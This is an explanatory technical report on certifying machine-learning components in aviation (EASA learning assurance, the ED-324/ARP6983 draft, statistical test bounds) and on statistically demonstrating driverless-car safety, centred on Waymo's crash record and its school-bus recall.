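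Most of a neural network's parameters are weights, the numbers that multiply the signals passing between units. A runway detector might have a weight of 0.0371. That weight affects the output for almost every image, so it doesn't correspond to any particular requirement, and no reviewer can tell whether 0.0371 is right and 0.0372 wrong. Reviewers can trace the program that runs the network to requirements, because it consists of a few loops that multiply, add and compare, but the same program would also run a network that fails to find runways.

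Coverage loses its value for a similar reason. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can reach 100%. They also note that a network's intended behaviour comes from training instead of written requirements. Engineers therefore lose their usual way of finding unintended functions in a component that is especially likely to have them.

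### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA calls its replacement "learning assurance". In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA defines this as all the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The component must then meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and handle new and disturbed inputs well enough.

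The errors in this definition are development mistakes, such as mislabelled images or test images that were accidentally included in the training set. A developer can correct all of them and still have a model that misses 1% of runways. The definition allows for this by requiring a level of performance, which ordinary software standards do not need to do.

The process for achieving learning assurance came from a project called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). EASA ran it in 2019 and 2020 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based flight software, using a visual landing aid as the example. A second project in 2020 and 2021 studied a camera system that detects other aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, set out the steps:

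1. **Requirements.** Engineers derive the component's requirements from those of the system, as in the V-model.
2. **Data management.** They collect and label data to suit the requirements, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training, they settle the performance measures, the candidate network designs, the method of choosing between them and the computers to use.
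4. **Training.** They train the candidates and compare them on the validation set until they have a single best model.
5. **Learning process verification.** They evaluate that model on the test set, estimate how it will perform on new inputs and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the machines used in development.
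7. **Inference model verification.** They check the converted model's running time, memory use and accuracy. (Inference means running a trained model.)
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** They check that the data match the requirements and that the developers used them correctly throughout.
9. **Requirements verification.** They test the complete system against its original requirements, again as in the V-model.

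Drawn as a diagram, the process forms a W. It descends to training, rises to evaluation on test data, descends again to implementation and rises to tests of the complete system. The outer ends are ordinary systems engineering, while the middle contains a statistical experiment and rules to protect it. For example, Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set invalidates any guarantee about performance on new data unless developers control it carefully.

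One half of the W-shaped process covers converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer, because conversion can change the model, for example through the rounding errors that Jia and Rinard studied. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects developers to document every conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. If the onboard computer changes later, developers have to work out which parts of the assurance to repeat.

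Engineers must be able to trace each version of a model back through its training run and data sets to the original recordings. If a detector misses gliders, they can then find out how many gliders the training set contained and who labelled them. They cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement, so the case for the model depends on the quality of the data and the results of the tests.

### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

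EASA's concept paper is guidance, which the agency applies project by project. A joint committee is drafting a general standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and its American counterpart SAE International formed the committee in 2019, and it includes manufacturers, universities and authorities. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a study of hardware for running neural networks, expects regulators to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, so that a company following it meets the corresponding regulations.

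SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides that committee members presented to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that August, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The draft's central unit is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run, assessed as a single entity. For a runway detector, the constituent would include the code that crops and rescales the camera image and the code that discards implausible detections. A network tested on correctly scaled images may fail on badly scaled ones, so the error rate of the network alone would be a poor measure of the detector's reliability. Existing standards continue to cover the rest of the aircraft's software and hardware.

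The first issue covers only supervised models that developers train and freeze before use. The aircraft therefore uses the same model that was approved, whereas US rules for medical devices let a manufacturer get some planned changes approved in advance. The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee has started to address separately.

### Assurance levels and the ceiling at level C

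Aviation has five assurance levels, A to E, set by the worst effect a failure could have. For large aeroplanes, EASA's certification guidance also pairs each effect with a maximum average probability per flight hour.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁷ |
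| C | Major: possible injuries, or a significant increase in the crew's workload | 10⁻⁵ |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or increase in workload | 10⁻³ (for reference only) |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

The targets apply to a failure's effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all altitude displays, and engineers use them mainly to calculate how much redundant hardware they need. DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software. Level C describes how rigorously a team developed the software, and nobody claims to have measured its failures at fewer than one in 100,000 hours.

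Developers cannot use ED-324 if the hazard analysis gives a level higher than C. The committee describes this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. EASA's concept paper sets the same limit for aircraft, because experience in service is limited and there are not yet methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, EASA's limit is level D.

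The two documents differ on ground systems for air traffic control, which have their own assurance scales. The committee's draft allows software at level 3 on one scale and level 2 on another, while EASA's paper excludes both. Engineers can normally give a component a lower level when an independent one backs it up, but EASA does not allow this for learned constituents.

Even level C is demanding for a camera-based detector. At 30 frames a second, it makes 108,000 decisions an hour. If any single wrong frame could cause a major failure, the target of 10⁻⁵ per hour would allow about one error in 11 billion frames. Designers therefore have to make single errors harmless, for example by tracking an object over many frames before the system acts on it.

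### Correct software and accepted error

One of the committee's August 2025 slides contains two statements, a few lines apart, about what it means for a model to be acceptable. One is the engineering view in its strictest form, that a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The other, that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", is close to the statistical view.

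The two views can fit together if the requirement is itself an error rate. Suppose a detector must make errors on at most 1.5% of images in its operating domain. A model with a true error rate of 1.0% meets this requirement and is "correct" in that sense, though it misreads one image in a hundred. A frozen network, like any other program, always gives the same answer to the same input, so the chance element comes from which inputs arrive. In the second half of the W-shaped development process, engineers also check correctness in a simpler sense, that the model on the aircraft reproduces the one they tested.

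Even on this reading, learned components differ from ordinary software, partly because a test can only estimate whether they meet the requirement. If a team accepts any model with at most 150 errors on 10,000 test images, it will accept a model with a true error rate of 1.6% about 22% of the time. Requiring the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below 1.5% cuts that chance to under 1%, but it also rejects some models that meet the requirement. The standard's yes-or-no verdict therefore needs a stated level of confidence.

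Whether the product passes also depends on how customers use it. The day-and-night detector meets the 1.5% limit with the mix of images in its test set, but not when half of its use is at night. Ordinary software can also fail when its surroundings change, but a program that handles every permitted input correctly stays correct no matter how often each input occurs.

Known errors are also handled differently. When developers of ordinary software find a wrong output, they fix the defect or record it in an open problem report that explains why it is tolerable. According to the slides, a "correct" model can have such reports. With a learned model, the 100 misread test images are all known wrong outputs, but the requirement permits them. An engineer has to look for patterns among them, because scattered errors may be tolerable but a failure on every snow-covered runway is not.

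Finally, the safety analysis must include a failure probability for the learned component, which analysts do not usually assign to software. In a fault tree, they assign failure probabilities to hardware and rely on the assurance level to deal with programming mistakes. If a detector misses 1% of aircraft even when it works as designed, the analyst must include that 1% in the tree. The analyst also cannot treat the misses as random hardware faults. If misses in successive frames were independent, the chance of two in a row would be 0.01%, but a network that misses a white aircraft against cloud will probably miss it again in the next frame, a thirtieth of a second later.

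Bezzecchi and colleagues report a related concern from the FAA, that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. The FAA wants requirements on the model itself, with evidence for each, covering its precision, behaviour inside and outside its operating domain, expected error, confidence in its outputs, sensitivity to small changes in the input and completeness of its data.

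The FAA has tried this approach on a low-risk product. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needed more computing power. The function is level D, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins documented the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on how such evidence could show compliance with existing rules. The case shows that a learned component can satisfy those rules, at least when a wrong output is only a mild hazard.

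### How many test examples a guarantee needs

A performance threshold is only as good as the estimate behind it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a guarantee that holds for any error rate and any number of examples. If developers fix a model before testing it on n independent examples from the distribution P, then

Pr(|p − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²),

where p is the error rate in the test, R(f) is the true error rate and ε is the margin. For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must equal 0.05, which gives

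n = ln(2/0.05)/(2ε²) = 3.689/(2ε²).

For a margin of 0.1 percentage points, ε is 0.001 and n is 3.689/0.000002, or about 1.84 million labelled examples. A person who labels one image every ten seconds would need about 5,100 hours, nearly three working years. A margin ten times narrower needs a hundred times as many examples, or 184 million.

The number is so large partly because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the model's error rate, so its figure has to cover every possible rate. Under the normal approximation, the same margin takes about 38,000 examples for a model that errs about 1% of the time and about 960,000 for one that errs half the time. Developers who expect a low error rate can get a guarantee with far fewer examples by using an exact binomial interval.

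The examples must be independent. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 1.84 million frames in 17 hours, but these can't be counted as 1.84 million examples because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

The model must also be fixed before the test. If developers compare 50 models on the same test set and keep the best, each of the 50 scores could be misleading. To keep the guarantee for whichever model they choose, they must divide the permitted 5% chance of error among all 50, which raises n to ln(2 × 50/0.05)/(2ε²), or about 3.8 million.

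### Why bounds based on training error are looser

Under objective LM-04 of EASA's concept paper, developers should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its true error rate. A bound based on training error needs no separate test set, so developers can train on all their data.

The difficulty is that the training examples have already served to choose the model. Training resembles the comparison of 50 models, except that it selects from every setting of the parameters. A network with k parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has at most 2³²ᵏ versions. Dividing the permitted 5% among them all gives a margin of

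ε = √((32k × ln 2 + ln(2/0.05))/(2n)).

The following margins are for one million examples.

| Model | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any fixed model, on separate test data | 0.14 |
| 5 parameters, on its training data | 0.76 |
| 13,000 parameters, the size of one ACAS Xu network | 38 |
| 7.5 million parameters, the size of SMIRK's detector | 912 |

With a margin of 38 points, a training error of 1% is compatible with a true error rate of 39%. A margin above 100 points is compatible with any error rate. Model size does not affect the first row, because the test examples were not used to choose the model.

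A bound that counts every possible version of the model is very pessimistic, because training never reaches most versions. Researchers have derived tighter bounds that depend on other quantities, such as the size of the weights or how much the model would change if the training data changed slightly. Experiments would have to show whether these bounds are tight enough for aviation.

### The MLEAP results

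EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), partly to answer that question. The partners were Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) covers three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech with at most 10% of words wrong, finding damage on aircraft surfaces with 95% accuracy, and reproducing the ACAS Xu tables.

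The MLEAP Consortium tried a selection of bounds on the generalisation gap, first on a small example and then on the aviation cases. It found that the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks, which adds confidence that performance on the test data will persist, but that they were inconclusive for deep networks. The consortium also warns that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a model that looks better by such a measure may do worse on new data.

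This is a problem for LM-04 more than for the use of deep networks, because a large independent test set still gives a tight margin for a network of any size. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the usual way of meeting the objective as extensive testing combined with theoretical analysis, and for deep networks most of the evidence has to come from testing. The consortium recommends adding simulation, statistical hypothesis tests and an analysis of where the errors occur.

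Neither kind of bound protects against distribution shift. Cima and colleagues say that any performance guarantee requires inputs in use to fit the distribution identified in development, and they propose runtime monitors to check this. A monitor that examines one image at a time can catch an image unlike any in the training data. However, it would raise no alarm if half of the day-and-night detector's use moved to the night, because each night image would resemble images in the training data. Detecting that change requires a record of how often each condition occurs across many flights.

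The project had less success in judging data sets before training. It identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, but none of the methods it tested could isolate even some of them. All gave vague results that experts had to interpret. The consortium considers this a basic problem, because measuring representativeness objectively requires exact knowledge of how the real phenomena are distributed, which is what the data are supposed to reveal.

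The consortium also assessed which methods suit which properties. Formal methods produce mathematical proofs, as Reluplex does, and statistical methods compute measures on test data. Empirical methods include field trials and expert judgement of a system's outputs. The table gives shortened entries.

| Property | Formal | Statistical | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | Not suitable, as the algorithm is probably too large | Suitable | Not suitable |
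| Stability of the trained or deployed model | Suitable | Suitable | Possible, with limited confidence |
| Bias and variance | Poorly suited | Suitable | Poorly suited |
| Robustness in corner cases | Possible in combination with statistical methods | Suitable | Possible for very specific catastrophic scenarios |
| Relevance: which parts of an input explain the output | Suitable in combination with empirical assessment | Not suitable | Expert judgement |
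| Reachability: which states the system can get into over time | Suitable | Not suitable | Not suitable |
| Use on large problems | Possible, but only locally | Possible through sampling | Needs human effort |

EASA uses "stability" for how a model handles small changes to ordinary inputs and "robustness" for how it handles adverse inputs. Bias is how far a model's predictions are off on average, and variance is how much they vary with the training data.

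These entries are judgements the consortium made in advance, not experimental scores, but they agree with earlier cases. Bak and Tran's search through reachable states found failures that random simulation had missed, and Google's researchers found differences between training runs by comparing test scores. The consortium recommends combining methods because proofs work only locally on large problems and sampling leaves gaps.

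### The rules in late 2026

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for turning its guidance into regulation. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it applies to systems that assist people (level 1 on EASA's scale of automation) or work in a team with them (level 2). These levels describe a system's authority and are separate from the assurance levels A to E.

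Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal, still to come, will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation, so the specifications are not yet binding.

EASA's guidance has moved ahead of its regulations. On 3 June 2026 the agency released a proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) extends the framework to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. It also explores level 3, advanced automation, where the human user may be at a remote location or absent. A person who can overrule the system is one of the safeguards at levels 1 and 2, so the safety argument at level 3 has to rely more on the component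 and the surrounding systems.

EASA (2026) also suggests, in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, that regulators ask applicants how they will detect data drift and falling performance in service after approval. Tracking these would provide the record of actual use that a single-image monitor lacks.

ED-324 is late. After SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025, the committee had about 1,800 comments to address. In August 2025, it was aiming to publish in June 2026. That June, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the document among standards under development, describing it as the first international standard of its kind. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page listed its status as "Draft", with a target date of 31 December 2026. The accompanying use cases, meant to show companies how to apply the standard, have a target date of June 2027.

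The delay matters to EASA, which had already worried that the standard might not be ready in time to support its new rules. Until the standard and the rules are final, companies have to agree with EASA on the evidence for each project, using the concept paper as a guide.

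## Driverless cars: proving a low failure rate by driving

Under EASA's guidance, an aircraft manufacturer builds most of its safety argument before the aircraft carries passengers. A company that runs driverless taxis can also take a purely statistical approach and divide the number of crashes on the road by the miles driven. The count covers the whole vehicle in real traffic, so the company needs no list of scenarios and no access to the model. It also doesn't have to guess the operational profile, as the estimates for a single component require, because the miles come from real use. But the method requires a great many miles, and the car and its surroundings must stay the same throughout.

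### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, independently of all other miles. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = ln(20)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

If a fleet drives n miles without a failure, its failure rate is, with 95% confidence, at most about 3/n per mile. This rule works when there are no failures, unlike the usual formula for a confidence interval.

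*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people die per 100 million vehicle miles. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, which is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it.

A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate could still fail this test, because it would average 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 55% chance of none. After one death, the total distance needed to support the same claim rises to about 435 million miles, and after two to about 578 million.

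A clean record over 275 million miles shows only that the cars are probably no worse than people. Measuring their death rate takes much longer. The 95% margin on a count of k deaths is about 1.96√k, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. To show an improvement, let λ₀ be the human rate and λ₁ the lower true rate of the cars. For an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference with 95% confidence, the fleet needs roughly

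n = λ₁(1.645 + 0.842)²/(λ₀ − λ₁)²

miles. If the cars are 20% safer than people, n is about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the hundred cars. If they are 5% safer, it is about 216 billion. Kalra and Paddock give a range from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles and conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before the cars go on sale.

### Why testing cannot show ultra-low failure rates

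Software engineers had met the same difficulty decades earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that limit, the mean time between failures is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a single copy on test would run for an average of 1.1 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and a sound statistical test needs several failures.

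Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this problem. In one program that the two NASA researchers examined, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. The remaining faults are rarer, so each takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less.

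Redundancy raises a similar problem. If three separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and vote on every answer, two of them should fail together about three times in 100 million hours, provided their failures are independent. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if failures were independent. Confirming independence at the failure rates aviation needs would again take an impractical amount of testing.

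Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treat a probability as a degree of belief and update it with evidence. Take an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is

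t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without failure is one half. An assessor who wants to claim an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion such hours, or start with a strong belief in the car's reliability based on something other than testing.

Engineers seek grounds for that belief in the design and how the team built it. They keep critical functions simple and separate, change trusted designs in small steps and follow stricter procedures where failure would be worse. Littlewood and Strigini thought this sensible but insufficient. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that probability is about 92%, which is far from near-certainty. They interpreted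 the aviation standards of the time as requiring a very low failure rate but certifying software by a method that could not demonstrate one. They contrasted this with the British nuclear industry, where assessors following its guidance never credited critical software with failing less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed greater reliability had to add separate protection.

Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found that their argument still held, although faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The weak points were now the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer is right. They also distinguished the claim that software may contain no faults, which good practice in removing bugs supports, from the claim that it has a particular failure rate. A short program might plausibly be free of faults, but a pedestrian detector that misses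 some people even when it works as designed cannot be, so its developers need to establish a failure rate.

A low enough failure rate is easier to prove by testing for driverless cars than for aircraft controls. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is roughly one death in 3.7 million hours, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is hundreds of times higher than the target rate for catastrophic failures in airliners. Car companies can also run thousands of vehicles at once.

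### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, publishes the most detailed crash record of any driverless service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The total was 220.6 million at the end of March, according to the record's previous edition, so the fleet was adding about 51 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would take about 16 months to drive the 275 million miles needed for the easiest test that Kalra and Paddock described in 2016. The practical barrier they identified has largely gone for that test, but Waymo drove these miles after opening the service, when a failure could already hurt the public.

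Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The benchmark comes from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights the benchmark by where its own cars drive. Waymo counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault, and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone.

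The comparison uses the number of vehicles in crashes per mile instead of the more familiar number of crashes per mile. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless-car company's record covers only its own cars, so it corresponds to the second figure. American police reports average about 1.8 vehicles per crash, so comparing the company's record with human drivers' crashes per mile would make its fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

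The next table gives the main results. The totals in the first three rows were calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals were calculated with Waymo's count modelled as a Poisson variable, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the human benchmark taken as exact.

| Crashes | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
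| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
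| Injury, with a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. On these streets, the service has had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The reduction varies by type of crash, though. Rear-end collisions make up about a sixth of injury crashes in the human benchmark but nearly half of Waymo's. The published totals do not show how often the Waymo car hit the other vehicle rather than being hit.

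The evidence on deaths is indirect. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries in its most severe category and does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference. With three crashes in the combined category, the upper end of the 95% interval is 3.2 per 100 million miles, about three times the national death rate of 1.09. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison shows why the driving record alone does not settle whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since many of the same crashes could cause either. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results also suggest that deaths would fall, but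 they depend on the accuracy of the simulator.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

When one group is much larger than the other, the precision of a comparison depends almost entirely on the number of events in the smaller group. For example, an earlier Waymo total was 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. The confidence interval for the reduction relative to human drivers hardly changes whether the human benchmark comes from 100 million miles or many billions. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss a few hundred million driverless miles, as critics commonly do, because Americans drive 3.2 trillion miles a year.

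Objections to the quality of the benchmark are better founded. US government researchers estimate that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The true share of unreported crashes may also differ between cities. But Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, where the reduction is also 82%, so the correction cannot account for most of the effect.

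The percentage for each city depends heavily on its human drivers, as the rates of injury crashes per million miles show.

| City | Million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |

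Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the crashes expected of human drivers, and without it the overall reduction would be about 73%. An error in the San Francisco benchmark would therefore affect the overall result more than an error in any other city's benchmark.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, leaving 736 from all companies. They judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22% of these to the police. Waymo's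 driverless cars had 64 of the police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. With 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 59% and 75%.

For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. Results for all police-reportable crashes varied much more by city: 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The two studies use different kinds of crash, periods and methods, so their San Francisco results do not directly contradict each other, but they show how much the reported percentage depends on which crashes researchers count. IIHS also found that the federal system cannot support continuous monitoring as fleets grow. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its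 driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

Empty cars may also bias the comparison, because a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside its cars, and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board. The similar reduction in airbag crashes is good evidence that empty seats explain only a small part of the result.

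The benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers and old cars. This is the right comparison for judging how road safety changes when Waymo replaces average driving, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober professional driver needs a different one. No public data give the miles driven by sober people alone. Insurance claims allow a comparison with newer cars. In a study of 25 million miles driven by Waymo cars, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for those in recent models, so the age of people's cars explains very little of the difference.

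### New software, new cities and snow

All these intervals assume a constant failure rate, but Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software versions. The company defends pooling them as common practice in vehicle safety research, and notes that recent versions carry the most weight because the fleet has grown. The pooled figure fairly measures the service's record so far, but a decision about the next release depends on how that release will drive.

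Suppose Waymo changed its software once a month and restarted its count of miles and crashes each time. At the pace of mid-2026, each release would drive about 17 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, a month without a death would give an upper limit of 18 per 100 million miles on the death rate, 16 times the human rate. A month without a serious-injury crash would give an upper limit of 0.18 per million miles, barely below the human benchmark of 0.21. Crashes causing any injury are common enough to reveal a bad release sooner. Waymo's average rate would produce about 11 in a month, against 64 for human drivers over the same distance, so a release that drove no better than people would soon stand out, though only after it had injured someone.

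Unlike drivers' weaknesses, which vary from person to person, a software fault is present in every car on the same release, so the cars can all fail in the same situation on the same day. Miles driven on the previous release can't reveal a fault that the new one introduced. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and an assessor who has only operating experience to go on must watch it run for a long time to rule that out.

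A new city changes the inputs, but the table of cities gives some reason for optimism. Waymo's injury rate stayed between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in five cities where human drivers' rates differ more than threefold. If the five cities were independent trials and an assessor began with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give a probability of 6/7, or 86%, that the next launch also succeeds. That is probably too low for a city similar to the first five, because Waymo tests in each city before it removes the human specialist, but it may be too high for a city that differs in an important way.

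Snow is one such difference. None of the five cities gets much of it, so the record contains almost no evidence about how safely people or Waymo's cars drive in it. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to run driverless cars in Denver, which has snowy winters. If the fleet drove its first million miles in snow without an injury crash, the upper limit on its injury crash rate in snow would be 3 per million miles, only slightly below the human benchmark of 3.77 for the existing cities. A proper comparison would also need a new benchmark, since people crash at a different rate in snow. Quartz (2026) reports a related concern among analysts that the cars have driven only on urban roads mapped in advance. The comparison also excludes freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them.

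The system is also changing. Waymo has begun testing its sixth-generation technology in a new model of car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. The driving record also depends on the whole operation, including remote staff who give the software information in unusual situations. If each of them had to help twice as many cars, the crash rate might change even if the software stayed the same.

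For these reasons Waymo takes the engineering view when it decides whether a release is safe enough. It tests each candidate against acceptance criteria and sets out the argument in a safety case. It uses its crash record only afterwards, as a statistical check on whether those judgements were sound.

### Carrying confidence from one version to the next

Discarding all earlier test miles at each release wastes evidence, because most of the software and streets stay the same, but counting those miles in full ignores the risk of a bad update. Bayesian statistics allow a compromise, but the result depends on the assessor's initial beliefs, and few people can honestly specify a complete probability distribution for an unknown death rate.

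Conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao have helped to develop, requires the assessor to state only one or two limited beliefs. It then gives the least favourable result that any probability curve fitting those beliefs would produce.

Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old release's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 90% sure that the update did not raise it. The assessor's chances of being wrong are then 5% and 10%, which add up to 15% in the worst case, where they do not overlap. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% sure that the new release's death rate is also at most a tenth of the human rate.

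The least favourable curve puts that 85% exactly at a tenth of H and the other 15% just above H, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from a good one. After n miles without a death, Bayes' theorem gives a confidence of at least

0.85e^(−0.1Hn) / (0.85e^(−0.1Hn) + 0.15e^(−Hn))

that the new release is no more deadly than human drivers. This reaches 95% after about 123 million miles, less than half of the 275 million that a fleet with no history would need.

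The reduction in test distance depends heavily on trust in the update. If the assessor is only 70% sure that the update did no harm, the required distance rises to 237 million miles. At 50% it is 321 million, more than the zero-failure rule requires, so under worst-case assumptions a belief this weak no longer reduces the driving required. The belief about the old release also needs support. Showing a tenth of the human death rate by driving alone would take 2.75 billion miles without a death, so the assessor's 95% confidence has to rest mostly on design evidence and data on less severe crashes. The method cannot supply that evidence, but it makes the assumptions explicit, so a critic can dispute the 90% and see how the required distance changes.

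### The school-bus recall

In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. A recall of a driverless car can consist of a formal notice to the federal regulator and a software update, with no garage visit. The Austin school district had reported about twenty incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year, some after Waymo had begun updating the software.

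American traffic law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, because children may cross the road in front of it. A car that drives past breaks the law even if no child is there. Waymo's published crash measures would count such an incident only if somebody got hurt. By June 2026, Waymo's cars in Austin had had 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and no serious-injury crashes. The cars can have this record and still pass school buses illegally, because stopped school buses make up a tiny part of the driving in any city and most illegal passes end without a collision.

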